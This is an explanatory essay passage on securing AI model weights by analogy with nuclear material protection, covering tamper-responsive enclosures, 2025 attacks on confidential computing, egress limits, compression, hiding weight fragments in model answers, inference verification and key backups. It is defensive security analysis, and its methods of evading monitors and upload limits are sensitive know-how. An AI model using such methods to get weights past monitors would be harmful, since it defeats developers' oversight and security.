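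The enclosure therefore protects the key even when the power is off. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that the device can also check the mesh for tampering while running. This may be necessary because calculating the key could take seconds, by Petrie and Aarne's estimate. In the example above, repeating a three-second calculation would detect tampering too slowly, so the device would also need an active sensor that responds within milliseconds.

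Another difficulty is that the enclosure has to produce the same key in a warm room and a cold one, but not after someone has drilled into it. If designers allow for more natural variation, the enclosure may also tolerate more damage.

Other researchers have tried to detect intrusion without a fine mesh around every part. In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), Staat, Tobisch and colleagues monitor the inside of a whole computer with radio waves, since a foreign object changes how the waves travel. Petrie and Aarne note that this prototype was tested only with metal probes. Götte and Scheuermann, in *Can't Touch This* (2022), spin the sensing mesh quickly around the electronics and use motion sensors to detect any attempt to stop it.

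### The 2025 attacks on confidential computing

Server processors that offer confidential computing do not normally come inside a tamper-responsive enclosure. In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, showed that physical access to a server's memory could defeat the processors' protection. The researchers used cheap equipment to extract secret keys from systems using Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Two other attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared a few weeks earlier, but they worked only on an older type of memory.

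The stolen keys included some that sign attestations, the statements showing what software a machine is running. The researchers could also compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing for AI chips, because it relies partly on the main processor. They could run AI workloads without any of the expected protection, according to The Hacker News (2025).

To keep a forged attestation from unlocking model weights, a developer can have its key service accept only machines that the developer has registered and keeps under guard, but then the security of the weights depends on the guards again.

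SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD issued advisories but said that attacks requiring physical access were outside their products' threat model. A product's threat model plays the same role as a nuclear site's design basis threat. According to SC Media, neither company planned a fix. Petrie and Aarne had already noted that NVIDIA did not claim to protect against sophisticated physical tampering.

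The companies' position is reasonable for customers who mainly fear remote hackers. It is less helpful to customers who want protection from the company running the computers, because its staff can reach the machines.

### Why an AI server is harder to enclose

A secure coprocessor can be a single card, while NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack with 72 AI chips and 36 main processors, according to VentureBeat. Petrie and Aarne put the heat from one of NVIDIA's earlier B200 chips at up to 1,200 watts. A rack of 72 such chips would give off up to about 86 kilowatts, all of which would have to get out through or around the enclosure.

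Air cooling needs openings in the enclosure, which an attacker might use. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside, and using radio to check that nobody has changed the foam's shape. In a liquid-cooled server, the coolant could stay in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

Repairs are also a problem, because it is safer never to open an enclosure once it has been sealed. Suppose each chip has a 2 percent chance of failing in a year, and the failures are independent:

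| Chips in one sealed enclosure | Chance that at least one fails within a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 percent |
| 8 | 15 percent |
| 72 | 77 percent |

Spare chips can make up for this. If the largest enclosure held 76 chips instead of 72, the chance of still having 72 working chips after a year would rise from 23 percent to about 98 percent. Spares are less useful where the chips' network has a fixed layout, because one dead chip can disrupt the connections between the others.

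Engineers could instead enclose each chip separately, which would let staff replace one without opening the rest. The data passing between chips would then need encryption. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would take about 3 percent of its computing power, and encrypting all its memory traffic about 11 percent. Dedicated circuits could reduce that overhead, and the NVL72 already encrypts the links across the whole rack.

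Size alone does not rule out a tamper-responsive server. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes the ENFORCER SRX1 as the first cloud-ready server certified to Level 4 of FIPS 140-2. But this is a vendor's description, and one certified server does not show that the same approach would work despite the heat and repairs of a rack full of AI chips.

### Proposals for AI chips

The most detailed proposal is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure containing an AI chip and a second processor that checks how the owner uses the chip. Tampering would erase the secrets on both, including the key that signs the second processor's reports. The enclosure could also disable the AI chip permanently, for example by blowing microscopic fuses.

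Permanently disabling chips mainly helps enforce rules on their use. Without this, a country that had agreed to limit its use of AI chips might break open the enclosures and use the chips freely. A developer who only wants to keep weights secret gains little from disabling a chip that has already erased its weights and keys.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building the protection into the chip. Thousands of security blocks would each check for a valid license before allowing the chip to work, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Like a weapon lock, this would stop unauthorized use of the hardware, but it would not by itself stop someone from copying weights out of a chip with a valid license.

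Petrie and Aarne estimated that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older chips in frontier AI development. Even if chip makers had started in April 2025, this would take until the end of 2028 at the earliest. Adding enclosures to existing chips would be faster, but attackers might find it easier to separate the protection from the chip.

TamperSec, a startup, is developing such enclosures for AI hardware. In a job advertisement, it sought engineers to design the sensor layers and test prototypes under heat and electrical interference, which suggests that the product was still in development. Another team says on PL Network that it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware at workshops and other events. Neither a job advertisement nor a demonstration shows how well an enclosure would withstand a skilled attacker. Petrie and Aarne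 think governments could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though it is hard to say how much defeating each one would cost.

Several proposals from 2026 rely more on protecting the building. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends purpose-built facilities with strictly separated sections and one-way data links, and argues that developers could build them with proven technology. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose recording fingerprints of all data entering or leaving a data center, but assume that someone physically monitors the site. Enclosures added around racks also need monitoring and inspection, according to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026).

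### False alarms and missed attacks

A sensitive enclosure will sometimes erase its keys when nobody is attacking it. Anderson considers temperature the worst cause. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40°C, so a device that erases itself when frozen may not survive delivery. Anderson's group bought some security modules on eBay and found that they no longer worked when they arrived.

Suppose an invented enclosure takes one reading a day. Ordinary changes in temperature vary the reading with a standard deviation of one unit, following a bell curve, while an attack raises it by five units. A company with 1,000 of these enclosures has to choose how large a change will trigger erasure:

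| Change that triggers erasure | False alarms across 1,000 enclosures | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | About 23 a day | 0.1 percent |
| 3 units | About 1.3 a day | 2 percent |
| 4 units | About one a month | 16 percent |

The best setting depends on what happens after an alarm. If staff can restore the keys in an hour, the company might accept 1.3 false alarms a day to catch 98 percent of attacks. If each alarm destroys a chip, false alarms at the same setting would destroy almost 500 chips a year. The company would probably choose a setting of four units instead, and miss about one attack in six. A more destructive response can therefore lead the company to choose a setting that misses more attacks.

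Even rare false alarms add up, as accidental foam releases do. If each enclosure had one false alarm per century, a training run using 10,000 chips, each in its own enclosure, would have one every three or four days.

A device can also respond to an attack in stages. *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* describes a prototype that can recognize two kinds of normal conditions and four kinds of physical attack. Its staged responses reduce false alarms, and it can recover from some of the false alarms that still occur. But a milder first response gives a real attacker more time. The researchers also had to add a defense against attempts to fool the machine-learning system.

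### Restoring the keys from a backup

Erasure protects against theft but can help a saboteur. Someone who cannot steal a key may still be able to set off the sensors and stop the service. If the erased key was the only one that could decrypt a developer's last copy of the weights, the developer would also lose the model. Owners therefore keep backups, which thieves can try to steal instead.

Suppose thieves have a 0.1 percent chance each year of getting a key out of a module and a 1 percent chance of stealing a backup copy of the key. The total risk is about 1.1 percent a year. Making the module ten times as secure would reduce that only to about 1.0 percent, while doing the same for the backup would reduce it to about 0.2 percent.

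When bank staff opened the lid of an early security module to change the batteries, the module erased its keys, and staff had to reload them. At first, the master key was kept on a memory chip or on paper, so a thief could pocket the chip or copy the paper. Banks responded by splitting the key into parts and keeping them in safes belonging to different departments.

Splitting the key into parts worked only if people followed the procedure. Anderson writes that managers often gave all the parts to the maintenance engineer to save themselves the trouble, and one dishonest engineer recorded the parts as managers entered them. Anderson also found cash-machine keys on paper in a bank branch's correspondence file, where any employee could have read them. More false alarms mean more reloading, which gives people more opportunities for these mistakes.

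AI developers can avoid keeping a backup for every server. If a server erases its copy of the file key, the key service can send another after staff inspect the machine and restore its ability to sign attestations. Only the master key needs a backup, which the developer could keep in a second tamper-responsive module at another site or split among several people.

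## Do these measures do for model weights what vaults do for uranium?

They do in part. A cap on how fast data can leave a network works much like a vault, because it slows thieves down while someone responds. Encryption has to work without a response, since a stolen file may need to stay unreadable for years with no one coming to recover it.

| Protection for weights | Nuclear counterpart | What they share | Where the match breaks |
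|---|---|---|---|
| Egress limit | Heavy container | The size of the target slows the thief | Thieves can compress a file or carry it out on a small drive |
| Encryption | Use control on a weapon | Having the object is not enough to use it | Thieves can copy the file and attack it for years |
| Key erasure | Smoke and foam | Sensors set it off during an attack | Erasure lasts but protects only one device |
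| Approval by several people | Two-person rule | An insider cannot act alone | The second person may approve access without watching what follows |

### Turning the size of a model into delay

An egress limit is a cap on how fast data can leave a protected network. It makes a large file behave somewhat like a heavy container, because thieves need time to get all of it out. If the file has M bits and the limit is r bits per second, the dwell time is:

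D = M/r

Suppose a model's weights consist of one trillion numbers, called parameters, and each takes up one byte. The file is then 8 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second and about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

A uranium store can keep its door shut most of the day, but a developer's connection has to carry answers to customers, so the developer cannot set the limit on outgoing data as low as it likes. *Text compression can be used to help secure model weights* (Rinberg, 2026) roughly estimates that OpenAI produces one terabyte of text a day, and that a frontier model is about the same size. Sending that much text takes about 93 megabits per second, which would let a thief send out a model of that size in a day. A thief who used the whole connection would be noticed, because no customer would get an answer. Using only a tenth of it would be harder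 to spot but would take ten days.

Compressing the answers lets the developer lower the limit. Rinberg describes a method in which a language model predicts each next word, so the sender transmits only what the prediction missed. On real chatbot conversations, specialized versions of this method reduced the text to about a tenth of its size. The terabyte of text would then need about 9.3 megabits per second, and stealing the invented model would take ten days even at full speed. Images, audio and video would need more bandwidth.

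*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), the paper behind Rinberg's post, also tests a more extreme method. A weaker model outside the protected network sends ten yes-or-no questions to a stronger one inside it, so the answers take up only ten bits. On easier tests, the method fixed 23 to 72 percent of the problems the weaker model had got wrong alone. On harder tests, it fixed 7 to 38 percent, which is too unreliable for a commercial service.

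Thieves can use compression too. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that thieves could shrink weights by a factor of 16 or more with little loss, which could cut the time for a theft from months to days. They tested this on small open models that started at two bytes per parameter. The invented model starts at one byte, so the same final size would be an eighth of the original:

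| What the thief sends | At 10 megabits per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| The full file | 9.3 days | 13 minutes |
| The file compressed to an eighth | 28 hours | 100 seconds |
| The compressed file, over ten routes at that speed | 2.8 hours | 10 seconds |

A thief can't shrink uranium like this, but parallel routes do have a nuclear counterpart. In the earlier vault example, extra thieves didn't help when they all had to share one lifting machine. A single cap on all data leaving a building has the same effect, while a separate cap for each server is like giving every thief a machine. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who takes over 10,000 servers and sends a small piece of the model from each. If each server had its own limit of 10 megabits per second, the whole hypothetical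 model would be out in 80 seconds, even without compression.

*Security Architecture*, part of the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, calls for physical bandwidth limits around the machines that hold the weights. These limits should prevent theft even if other security measures fail. If a transfer between groups of machines is too large for the limit, the data would have to travel on encrypted drives.

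Drives are also the easiest way around an egress limit. Someone could carry out on a pocket-sized drive a file that takes nine days to send over a slow connection, so the data center still needs guards and exit searches. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests a building with one entrance, where staff work in groups of five who watch one another and pass through scanners on the way out.

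In 2024, Redwood Research hoped that upload limits could do more than delay theft. If everything a model ever wrote took up less space than its weights, a cap on total uploads could stop theft over the network even if nobody was watching. Redwood's post gave about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could fairly cheaply rule out theft by anyone who did not get past physical security, and about a 60 percent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defense. Rinberg's later estimate makes ruling out such theft look harder. Even compressed tenfold, a year of OpenAI's text would be about 36 times the size of the model. That total covers the whole company, so the ratio could be lower for a single data center or for a powerful model that few customers use.

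### Will anyone notice the theft?

An egress limit that only slows a thief down depends on detection, as a vault does. The thief gets the whole model if nobody spots the nine-day transfer, but if monitors spot it on the fifth day, responders have about four days to cut the connection.

Brown and colleagues model this by giving the defender a fixed chance of detecting the theft each day. If that chance is 10 percent, the defender would catch the full 9.3-day transfer about 62 percent of the time, but the compressed 28-hour transfer only about 11 percent of the time.

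Thieves can hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers, for example by slightly changing the wording, which makes the theft harder to detect. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking for this on a separate, trusted machine. The machine takes a customer's question and the random seed the server was supposed to use, and works out which words the real model would probably have chosen. Chips differ slightly, so the match is never perfect, which leaves a little room for hidden data. In a test with a 30-billion-parameter model, the check left less than 0.5 percent of the traffic usable for theft. For a one-terabyte model, that would extend a one-day theft to more than 200 days.

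By then the model might be out of date. Nuclear guards do not have this advantage, because plutonium stays useful to a thief for centuries. But a developer that relies on this advantage has to be right about how quickly its models lose their value.

Material accounting, which can expose a slow theft of uranium, doesn't work for weights. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the inventory difference is zero however many copies a thief makes.

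Developers have to look for indirect signs of theft, such as unusual traffic or access at odd times. They can also plant decoys, such as fake model weights that nobody would have a legitimate reason to open. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes plans for these from October 2024. Brown and colleagues favor hidden marks in the weights that can help show where a stolen copy came from. They found these marks cheap and reasonably robust, but useful only after someone finds the copy.

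### Why nobody can recapture a copy

When the authorities recover a stolen container of uranium, the thief no longer has it. Recovering a stolen file achieves much less, because the thief may have made other copies and searchers cannot prove they have found them all. Rinberg thinks a developer is unlikely to get stolen weights back. In nuclear security terms, containment is the last strategy left, because recapture is not realistic once the thief has a usable copy outside the network.

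An incomplete theft is less serious for weights than for uranium. A thief who leaves with 90 percent of the uranium has most of what they came for. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it, so responders who cut the connection late may still deny the task. Their estimates depend heavily on this assumption, but a thief might be able to repair a nearly complete model.

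### Anthropic's egress limits since 2025

Anthropic announced its egress limits in May 2025 as part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. It called them "preliminary" and did not say how fast data could leave. It expected eventually to set the limits low enough that an attacker who had taken over much of its network would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed. To introduce the limits, the company had to work out how data was leaving its systems, and this had already helped it detect and respond to attacks. In a longer report, Anthropic called the limits a step toward networks with no outside connection, which it thought might eventually be necessary.

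Anthropic has since kept the limits and added other controls. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists the limits first among ten notable controls. It describes the weights as "multi-terabyte," so at a given speed they would take longer to send than the invented model. The company's August report lists the same ten controls but redacts its caveats about six of them, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

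The newest measures check traffic. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports in an October update that the company has built a prototype to check that answers come from a specific set of weights. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, had proposed much the same idea. Anthropic also now signs all text its models send internally, which has revealed one harmless error. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, although in May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two.

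ASL-3 does not require these controls to stop government programs that specifically target Anthropic, or insiders who have regular access to the systems that process weights. In May 2025, the month it introduced the limits, Anthropic narrowed the standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders. It had previously excluded only the most capable ones working for a state. As with a design basis threat, meeting the standard does not make the weights safe from the attackers it leaves out. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic believes that no frontier developer can yet stop the most capable states.

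Anthropic also expects thieves to become more interested in stealing weights as developers make it harder to misuse a model through a customer account or to train a copy on its answers.

OpenAI has taken some comparable steps. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI kept internal systems offline unless staff got explicit approval to connect them. Keeping a system offline is stricter than limiting its data transfer speed, but a model that serves customers has to be online.

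eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI also halts a suspicious process if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At 10 gigabits per second, the entire invented model would have been copied out 17 minutes before that deadline. At 10 megabits per second, only about 0.2 percent of the uncompressed file would have left by then. Whether a 30-minute response is fast enough therefore depends on the egress limit.

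### Encryption and weapon locks

A thief who steals a locked weapon or an encrypted file cannot use it as it is. The file is safer in one respect, because it is useless without its key, while a locked weapon still contains plutonium or uranium that the thief could extract.

But a thief can make spare copies of the encrypted file and spend years trying to decrypt them without the owner knowing about the theft. The encryption therefore has to hold for as long as the weights are valuable, even if researchers find new weaknesses, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in some widely used cryptography in 2026.

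A weapon can also stay locked for years, whereas weights have to be readable on a chip whenever the model runs. Encryption may well protect an unused backup better than a vault would. A model in use is more like the uranium that staff at Oak Ridge are processing outside the storage building.

### Key erasure and smoke

Hardware that erases its keys resembles a room that fills with smoke, but smoke only delays thieves, because it eventually clears and the material is still there. Once a device has erased its keys and cleared its memory, thieves have nothing left to take from it, however long the guards take to arrive.

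Erasure does not stop a hacker who copies the weights over the network without triggering the sensors. Guards at a vault face a simpler problem, because smoke slows anyone in the room, however they got in.

The two kinds of protection work best together if attackers seize the whole building. Rinberg suggests that enclosures that destroy a chip when someone opens them could stop attackers from extracting the weights from the hardware, while an egress limit slowed theft over the network. The authorities would then have time to retake the data center before the attackers got the weights out. In this one case, recapture would work much as it does at a nuclear site. Rinberg presents the idea as speculative, because a government might know how to remove the enclosures.

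### Two people at a vault and two people online

The two-person rule carries over most directly. At Anthropic, an employee who wants access to weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires.

However, partners in a vault are supposed to watch each other work, while an online approver may see only the request. Like the check on approved operations at Doel 4, online approval also does nothing to stop someone who never asks for it, such as a hacker who bypasses the approval system.

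Servers that run the model read the weights constantly, so nobody can approve each use. A developer has to rely instead on restricting what software can run on those servers and checking what comes out of them.

### Using a model without stealing it

An attacker who can run the model where it is may not need to steal it. Redwood Research thinks such unauthorized use is probably much less harmful than theft, because the developer can eventually find the intruder and end the access, but that it could still cause huge problems. An egress limit does little to prevent it, since a dangerous answer may be only a few kilobytes. The nuclear counterpart is an attacker who assembles an improvised nuclear device inside the building.

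Anthropic had a milder breach in April 2026. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at companies that label training data exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and got a key that let them use several models, including Mythos Preview. They did not get any weights. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but by then they had been able to use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Almost all of the delay was in detection, as in the 2012 intrusion at Y-12.

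### Protecting weights from sabotage

Encryption and egress limits do not stop someone from destroying a data center. They also do little to delay a saboteur who can already change the weights, because the saboteur does not have to get anything out. *Threat Model*, another part of the draft SL5 standard, therefore treats confidentiality (keeping the weights secret), integrity (keeping them unaltered) and availability (being able to use them) as separate aims. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would count both theft of a model's weights and malicious changes to them as critical safety incidents.

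If a data center is destroyed, a developer with backups at other sites can load the same model elsewhere, but no backup can undo a release of radioactive material.

Altered weights could be worse than destroyed ones, because the model might keep running without anyone noticing the change. An integrity check can catch this. The developer keeps a fingerprint of the approved file on a separate system and compares it with the current file's fingerprint before loading the model, much as a key service checks an enclave's software.

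The fingerprint check works like a seal on a container. It can show that the weights have not changed since the developer approved them, but not that they were right to begin with. If a saboteur corrupted the model during training, the developer would approve the corrupted model's fingerprint. Someone who could change both the file and the stored fingerprint would also pass the check. Anthropic's prototype for checking answers could help later on, since answers from altered weights should not match those from the approved model.

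### How far the comparison holds

The best argument for the comparison is that vaults and encryption both protect the target after thieves have got past the outer defences. Thieves who reach a locked container still have to open it, just as thieves who copy an encrypted file still have to decrypt it. A developer can therefore plan for attackers who get in, as a nuclear site does when it relies on denial of task. This protection is especially valuable to a company whose attackers might get in through an employee's laptop, a supplier's software or a cloud provider.

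The best argument against the comparison is that nuclear delay only has to last until guards arrive. A wall that holds for 15 minutes is enough if the guards need ten. Encryption has no such deadline. The dwell time D is practically endless while the key is secret, but if a thief gets the key, D falls to almost nothing for every copy encrypted with it. A faster response cannot make up for the lost delay, because the copies are already out of reach.

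This objection is convincing for encryption, even though a good cipher with a secret key should outlast any wall. Guards can time a mock attack on a wall and add a few minutes of delay if it falls short, but no exercise can show that a cipher will hold for ten years. If the cipher fails, the developer cannot add protection to a copy that has already been stolen.

The objection is much weaker against egress limits. They give people time to act, and responders can work out how much time they need from the size of the model, the speed of the connection and how quickly they notice a theft. The nuclear timing condition applies to these limits almost unchanged. Responders deny the task if they cut the connection before the thief has enough of the model to use.
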